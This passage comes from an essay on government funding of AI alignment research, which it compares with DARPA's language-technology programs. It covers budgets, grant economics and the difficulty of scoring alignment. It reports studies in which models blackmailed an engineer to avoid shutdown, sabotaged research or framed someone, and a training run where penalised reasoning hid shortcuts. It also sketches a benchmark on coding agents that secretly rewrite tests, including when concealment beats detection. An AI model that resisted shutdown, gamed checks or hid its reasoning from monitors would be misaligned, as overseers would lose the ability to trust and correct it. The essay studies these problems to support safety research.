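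AITE will probably steer research much less than the language tests did. Participation is voluntary, and no research contract depends on the scores. Outside organizations can propose tasks, whereas in the language programs a program manager chose them. A company may find it useful to learn how its model handles unfamiliar images, but it is unlikely to reorganize its research around 641 quantum dot problems.

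The initial tests also measure ability rather than alignment. A model that reads genome images perfectly could still deceive its users. NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks, so the scores are weak evidence of a model's general reliability. NIST plans to add language tasks later, but scoring alignment this way is a harder problem.

### What the funders ask for and leave out

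| Program | Main topics | Excluded or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Rare events, monitoring, internal logic, evidence of safety | Attackers, ordinary gains in accuracy |
| Alignment Project | Preventing dangerous actions, designing systems that do not attempt them | Human misuse of AI, which AISI's Challenge Fund covers |
| Safeguarded AI, since the change | Proof tools, verified software and control systems | Training a specialized AI, international agreement on gatekeepers |
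| AI Forge | Interpretability, control, robustness, assurance | Flattery and manipulation of ordinary users, whether to slow development |

In 2023, NSF excluded research on attackers, so a researcher studying poisoned training data was ineligible. Three years later, NSF was helping to run a program that specifically asked for this work. A new grant to that researcher could reflect a change in what NSF would fund rather than a change in the researcher's interests, so it should not be counted as evidence of steering.

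A funder can also influence research by treating a disputed question as settled. DARPA asks how to protect systems that keep learning while in use, and states that the operational benefits of this outweigh the risks. A team can get money to make such learning safer, but would have trouble getting money to show that the military should avoid it.

The programs also differ on whose wishes an AI should follow. DARPA mostly refers to the operator's intent, which is natural for an organization with a chain of command. ARIA has asked social scientists how people affected by a system could help decide which risks are acceptable. A military system that always obeyed its operator would meet much of DARPA's definition of control, but the people it affects might still consider its risks unacceptable.

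In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 AI company employees urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. None of these programs was set up to provide that. Such tools might measure how much of its own research an AI system is doing, or verify that a company has slowed down. They would be useful only if governments or companies agreed to act on the results, so a research grant could meet only part of the request.

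The second AI Forge list, which appeared after the letter, includes controlling AI that carries out research and experiments on its own. The timing is weak evidence that the letter had an effect, because DARPA had already planned to revise the list, and the first version included the containment of AI systems that do scientific research.

### How much money this is

The figures below use the exchange rate of July 2025.

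| Program or funder | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million |
| Alignment Project | $36 million |
| Safeguarded AI | $79 million |
| Open Philanthropy's technical alignment grants, 2024 | $12 million |
| GALE, fiscal 2006 to 2011 | $250 million |
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion |

The first three programs total about $135 million over several years, some of it from companies and philanthropies. GALE cost nearly twice as much, before adjusting for inflation, and concentrated on translating two languages into English. The governments are therefore trying to influence a broader field with less money.

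The sums are still large compared with philanthropy. The Alignment Project's budget is three times what Open Philanthropy gave to technical alignment in 2024, although the British money covers more than one year. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025) calculated the Open Philanthropy figure and described the foundation, which is also Transformer's main funder, as the largest philanthropic funder in the area. Canada and Australia also support the Alignment Project, but its announcements do not give their shares.

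Companies rarely disclose what they spend on alignment, and much of that money pays for staff and computing that also serve other purposes. A company that employed 100 alignment researchers at a total cost of $500,000 each per year would spend $50 million a year before paying for any computing, which is more than the Alignment Project's total funding. Government grants can still make a large difference to university researchers or to topics that companies ignore, but they are unlikely to determine how much alignment work the largest companies do.

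The Genesis Mission, a US program led by the Energy Department to use AI for science, has a budget about 37 times the combined total of the three alignment and safety programs. Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* that the mission selected 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. The budget comparison is imperfect because the mission also pays for data sets and research facilities, and some of its projects may improve reliability.

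*U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the $5 billion comes partly from NSF and other existing agencies, while total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. At a congressional hearing, lawmakers asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up. Under these conditions, NSF can take part in AI Forge but has less room to fund safety projects that researchers propose themselves.

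## Where the language case applies to alignment research and where it fails

DARPA could steer language research because four conditions held reasonably well. Researchers changed topics for the money, testers could tell a good transcript from a bad one, a better score usually meant progress on the problem DARPA cared about, and contractors could get the data, computers and users they needed. Governments are spending less on alignment than DARPA spent on GALE, so they depend even more on these conditions.

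### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

DARPA's tests drew speech researchers into computational linguistics, but nobody measured how much money each move took. The best measurements of this kind come from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Scientists can propose almost anything to NIH, but the agency also requests applications on topics it has picked. The paper examines how far from their own work scientists would go to win that targeted money.

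Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary of an early draft, explains that Myers used grants from 2002 to 2009. The measure of similarity was how much of the wording in a request also appeared in a scientist's earlier abstracts. Myers then estimated an equation of this form:

**Chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money − d × expected rivals**

Leaving out the last term would make scientists seem less interested in money than they are, because a large sum also attracts competitors, which puts some scientists off. Myers first predicted each scientist's chance of applying from similarity and money alone, then added up the other scientists' chances to get the expected number of rivals, and finally estimated the full equation. Comparing *b* with *c* shows how much extra money offsets a given loss of similarity.

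It takes a lot of money to get scientists to change topics. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10 percent more expected funding shifts a scientist's topic by about 1 percent on the similarity scale. According to the abstract of Myers's 2018 draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Myers calls a shift of that size "a qualitatively small difference". Dinerstein's example of a modest change is a vaccine researcher who takes up a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animals and methods.

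If a fourfold increase adds $1 million a year, the starting grant was about $330,000 a year. The Alignment Project's average grant would come to about $300,000 a year if spread over two years. Its applicants had less than a one in 13 chance of winning, so an application was worth at most about £34,000 on average. If alignment resembled medicine, so small an expected sum would not lead anyone to change topics much, and most of the applicants were probably already working on something close.

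But Myers's price probably overstates the funding needed to draw researchers into alignment. A biologist who changes topic may have to replace equipment and animals, while an economist who starts to study incentives for AI systems can keep the same mathematics. Doctoral students should need even less funding, because they have no earlier specialty to give up. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) stresses that the costs of switching are large for scientists who have already begun their careers.

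It also matters whether scientists stay in the area they were steered toward. Dinerstein reported that many went back to their main interests when the award ended. But Myers's later slides give the answer "yes" to the question "Are re-directions persistent?", and the author's own later reading is the better guide. Steering is expensive, but targeted grants also attracted more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost.

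Government money might also work indirectly, by changing what companies spend on research. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested whether government money adds to private research or replaces it. A simple comparison could mislead, since officials may favor industries that are already growing. Defense research budgets depend partly on wars and foreign policy, so the study used predicted changes in those budgets to isolate the effect of the money. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, notes that defense research spending rose sharply across developed countries after 2001.

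The study covered industries in many of these countries and individual French firms. When government funding of research in an industry or firm rose by 10 percent, private funding there rose by 5 to 6 percent. ITIF puts the increase at 4.3 percent for defense research. If a government spends $1 billion on research in an industry and companies spend $3 billion, a 5 to 6 percent increase means that another $100 million from the government would bring in $150 million to $180 million from the companies.

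This is evidence against the worry that companies cut their own research when a government pays for more, but it is not evidence of steering, because a company can spend the extra money on anything. The estimate is also hard to believe when the government's share is tiny. If governments spent $50 million a year on alignment and companies spent $1 billion, it would imply that another $5 million of public money brings in at least $50 million of private money.

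### Scoring good intentions

Testers can score a machine's transcript by comparing it with a careful human one, but alignment researchers have no such standard for judging a model's intentions. People disagree about what an assistant should do in many situations, and the situations that worry these researchers most are rare, dangerous or still in the future. Researchers therefore invent scenarios and hope that a model's behavior in them predicts its behavior elsewhere.

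*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of how this can go wrong. In earlier research, Anthropic had placed models in fictional dilemmas with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. Models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy. They generated similar scenarios, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table gives average results on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Size is in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads.

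| Added training data | Size | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, although a program manager who saw only the last column would be equally satisfied with the last two rows. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did train this way, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison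 doesn't prove that the training method caused the difference.

The advice data worked better on the audit, although it looks much less like the test, since the user has the dilemma and the model only explains what to do. This is encouraging because it means researchers can find training methods that carry over to situations unlike the training data. They could tell the two methods apart only because the audit resembled neither set of training data.

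LORELEI's researchers could expose a similar weakness in a Kinyarwanda translation system with only a few dozen sentences that native speakers had translated, but nobody can collect comparable examples of what a future model will do when it has a real opportunity to escape supervision.

The blackmail test was also an odd choice of measure. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that its point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". A vivid example can serve that purpose well without being representative of the ways a model misbehaves. Even the AI's name in the story mattered, as Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more on one test when the AI had a name other than Claude.

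Another approach is to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) warns about using this reasoning as a score. According to the passage reproduced in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), Google examined a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent, but solution features associated with cheating became 26 percent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

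If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26 percent, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. A tester who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. Google also looked at a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning. Mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty very likely caused the drop.

Franz Josef Och's translation system had also learned to score well on BLEU at the expense of word error rate, but anyone who read both languages could check the output. In Google's run, the penalty damaged the evidence a tester would use. Tests can also be developed only after a model's release. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet.

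Models may also recognize that they are being tested, whereas a 1993 speech recognizer would have made the same errors whether or not NIST was counting them. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so these models could not have read about it. But a model can also guess from an artificial situation that it is being tested, and some models write this in their reasoning. A model that guesses this may not act on it, but its good behavior becomes harder to interpret.

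### Safety scores that rise with ability

Even an honest score can measure the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues asked whether common safety tests measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They combined dozens of models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one number per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. That number explained about three quarters of the variation in those scores. They then checked how closely each safety test's scores correlated with it.

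Ren and colleagues found that scores on many AI safety tests, including a well-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, closely followed models' general ability. Resistance to prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked less safe because they knew more. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety.

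The choice of formula can determine which kind of test a funder gets. Suppose a funder wants models to state their confidence honestly. It could use calibration error, which is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, or the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better for both.

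| Model | Right answers | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stronger | 90% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The weaker model's stated confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, while the stronger model's accuracy doesn't justify the certainty it reports. The stronger model still gets a better Brier score because it knows more answers. A program that paid for better Brier scores would therefore mostly fund gains in knowledge. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real models, where the Brier score correlated closely with general ability and calibration error did not.

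Ren's finding is a reason to choose safety tests carefully and compare similar models, not to give up on the tests. A property that improves with ability can still matter, though a funder would want to know that it will probably improve without a grant. A correlation across many models also can't show whether a particular method makes a given model safer. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of the same model, so a stronger starting model can't explain their gains. They also mention that Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misbehave in their dilemmas than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

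Steering is also difficult because research results get used in areas the funder did not choose. Myers's slides summarize a study of NIH money by Azoulay, Li, Graff Zivin and Sampat. NIH reviewers score applications, but the agency funds them by rank, so some research areas get extra money for reasons that have little to do with their promise. The study found that every $10 million of this extra money led to 2.3 more industry patents, and that half of those patents were for diseases other than the intended one.

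Such spillovers are a bonus in medicine and translation. DARPA lost nothing when Google used DARPA's Arabic data to build a consumer product. In alignment, however, a method that makes models easier to direct may also make them more useful, and a company may then release a stronger model sooner. NSF's 2023 rule against projects that improved safety mainly through accuracy excluded the most obvious cases, but no rule can control what others do with a published result.

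### Access to models and customers

A laboratory that entered the 1993 dictation test needed a computer, recordings and the scoring program, and DARPA made sure the last two were available. The laboratory did not have to ask competitors for permission to look inside their recognizers. Alignment researchers often need a company's permission to look inside its models, because the most important models belong to a few companies.

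Outside researchers sometimes have enough computing power but lack access to a company's models and training runs. The most efficient data set in Kutasov's experiments had only 3 million tokens, which a university could afford to train on. But the team also used a Claude model that had not yet been trained as an assistant, which Anthropic doesn't give out. An outside group could repeat the experiment on a model that anyone can download, but it wouldn't learn whether the result holds for Claude. Google's finding about penalties came from a training run that outsiders would not have known about.

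Other questions do need large computers. Kutasov and colleagues checked whether the benefits of their training survived later reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards. Checking this at the scale of a new commercial model would mean repeating much of the company's training. Government grants of a few hundred thousand pounds can't pay for that. A government could instead require access to models as a condition of its contracts, or pay a public institute to run outsiders' experiments on company models.

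The language programs also had customers who could use a half-finished product. Central Command sorted documents using translations too rough to publish. A partly reliable alignment method can be useful too, such as when it is one of several checks on a coding agent. But its main customers are the companies that build the models, and they can ignore it. A defense department that buys AI systems has more influence because it can refuse a system that arrives without evidence. Research funded by AI Forge therefore has a better chance of being used than research funded by most university grants, at least in systems the military buys.

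### A common task for honest reporting

Suppose a funder wants a coding agent to tell its user when it has taken a shortcut, such as rewriting a test instead of fixing the program. This is a favorable case because a computer can record everything the agent does.

The tester first writes 3,000 repair jobs, each with rules about what the agent may change. Some jobs have no honest solution, so the agent has to admit failure or cheat. Software logs every change, and the tester compares the log with the agent's final message to the user. The first problem is that users would disagree about some cases. If an agent deletes an obviously outdated test, some would call that cheating and others good judgment. The tester could expect as many disputes as LORELEI's annotators had about what disaster victims needed. Keeping only the jobs on which everyone agrees would make the score reliable but leave out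 many of the decisions that matter.

Every team then starts from the same downloadable model, with the same amount of computing time. This answers much of Ren's objection, since nobody can win by bringing a stronger model. Teams get 1,000 jobs for training and 1,000 for checking their progress, and the tester keeps the rest secret. Half of the secret jobs should come from other kinds of work, such as bookkeeping, because Kutasov's results show that success on familiar scenarios can mean little. After a few rounds, though, teams would start to train for bookkeeping too, and the tester would have to find new kinds of work.

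The score needs to reward useful work as well as honesty, or an agent could win by doing nothing. Let an honest repair earn 1 point, an admitted failure or shortcut 0, and an unreported shortcut −5. If the tester catches a share *q* of unreported shortcuts and mistakes the others for honest repairs, the average result of an unreported shortcut is:

**(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−5) = 1 − 6q**

Admitting failure earns 0, so cheating does better on average whenever *q* is below one sixth. A larger penalty would lower that threshold, but it would also push teams toward agents that confess to things they haven't done or refuse difficult jobs.

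A tester who catches more than one sixth can still pick the wrong winner. Here are two agents that each do 100 jobs.

| Agent | Honest repairs | Admitted failures or shortcuts | Unreported shortcuts | Score if the tester catches all | Average score if the tester catches a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 58 |
| B | 50 | 49 | 1 | 45 | 49.5 |

B is better by the funder's values, but a tester who catches a quarter of the unreported shortcuts will usually rank A first. The other teams would then copy A's method at the next workshop. In the speech tests, copying the winner was one of the system's great advantages.

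The tester can estimate *q* by planting shortcuts and counting how many the scoring software finds, much as NIST planted trojans for TrojAI. But teams will train their agents against the score, which favors the kinds of shortcut the software misses. The software may then keep finding the planted shortcuts while missing more of the real ones. Staff would need to inspect a random sample of jobs by hand each round, which is slow and expensive, though probably no worse than the editing GALE paid for.

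An agent may also behave differently when its instructions look like a test. To check for this, the tester could mix in real jobs from companies that agree to take part and see whether shortcuts are more common there. But real jobs come without an answer key, so *q* would be lowest on these jobs, where the tester most needs it to be high.

Finally, the owner of a leading commercial model has to try the winning method on it, because nobody else can. If the method works there, the funder will have helped produce agents that more often admit to a kind of cheating that people know how to look for, which is useful. But the funder would learn very little from this design about a model that could reliably deceive the tester, because such a model would drive *q* toward zero and get an excellent score.

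### For and against a DARPA-style program

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) concludes that DARPA's way of funding suits research that has a practical mission, involves early-stage technology, and belongs to a field where good ideas do not easily reach the people who could develop them. Alignment fits this description rather well. Its mission is clear in broad terms, its methods are young, and much of the relevant knowledge is inside companies that compete with one another.

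Advocates of the model put most weight on the program manager. *Fund Organizations Not Projects* (Institute for Progress, 2022) reports former DARPA director Arati Prabhakar's view that empowering program managers is a big part of why the model works. The paper itself argues that "coupling power (money) and responsibility (research design) is simply common sense", and that federal funding otherwise tends to avoid risk. It uses this argument to support funding independent research organizations, so the argument favors giving authority to whoever designs the research, whether or not they work at DARPA.

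The argument is stronger for alignment than for many subjects because the field changes quickly. A manager can replace a test as soon as teams learn to exploit it, and can stop paying for work that companies have started to do themselves, as ARIA did in 2025. The manager can also pay rival teams to share data and failures, which companies have little reason to do.

The main objection is that a manager has to commit to a test of success before the research begins. DARPA could set GALE a target of 95 percent accuracy because everyone understood roughly what an accurate translation was. A manager who promised to cut average misbehavior on Anthropic's three tests from 22 to 1 percent could have met the target with the training that left results on the separate audits unchanged. With contracts at stake every year, teams would have a strong incentive to choose that training.

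Azoulay and Li argue for open-ended grants by citing two famous successes, RSA encryption and the cancer drug Gleevec. Both benefited from public grants that "were not earmarked with these specific outcomes in mind". The funders they name include the Defense Department as well as NIH and NSF, so language technology was not the only field to receive the "patient money" that its older researchers remember. But two successes can't show how often such grants fail, and the failures are rarely written about.

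A 2011 study by Azoulay and colleagues is better evidence. It compared medical researchers on NIH grants with similar scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute supported for longer periods without demanding early results. The Hughes scientists explored more new topics and had more big successes and more flops. The institute picks its scientists carefully, so some of the difference may come from the people rather than the funding terms.

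Myers's slides also present a theoretical argument from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Suppose one technology sells today and another may sell later. A scientist who improves the second now will probably see a competitor overtake that work before anyone pays for it, so most scientists work on the first. Society benefits no matter who gets the credit, so it would be better off with more effort on the second. This shortfall grows as competition increases. Research on controlling models much stronger than today's is a good candidate for the neglected technology, and competition among AI companies is fierce.

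Long grants also have drawbacks in alignment research. A five-year grant to study a 2026 model may outlast interest in that model, and long grants with few conditions tend to go to people the funder already knows. Myers also points out that high switching costs already keep some scientists in unfashionable fields, which preserves a little of the variety that Acemoglu argues for.

Contracts with yearly tests seem like a good way to fund work on unreported shortcuts or planted backdoors, where a tester can eventually establish what the system did. They seem less suitable for research on whether good behavior in tests will last in a much stronger model, because nobody knows yet what to measure, and a team may need several years to discover that its first measure was wrong.
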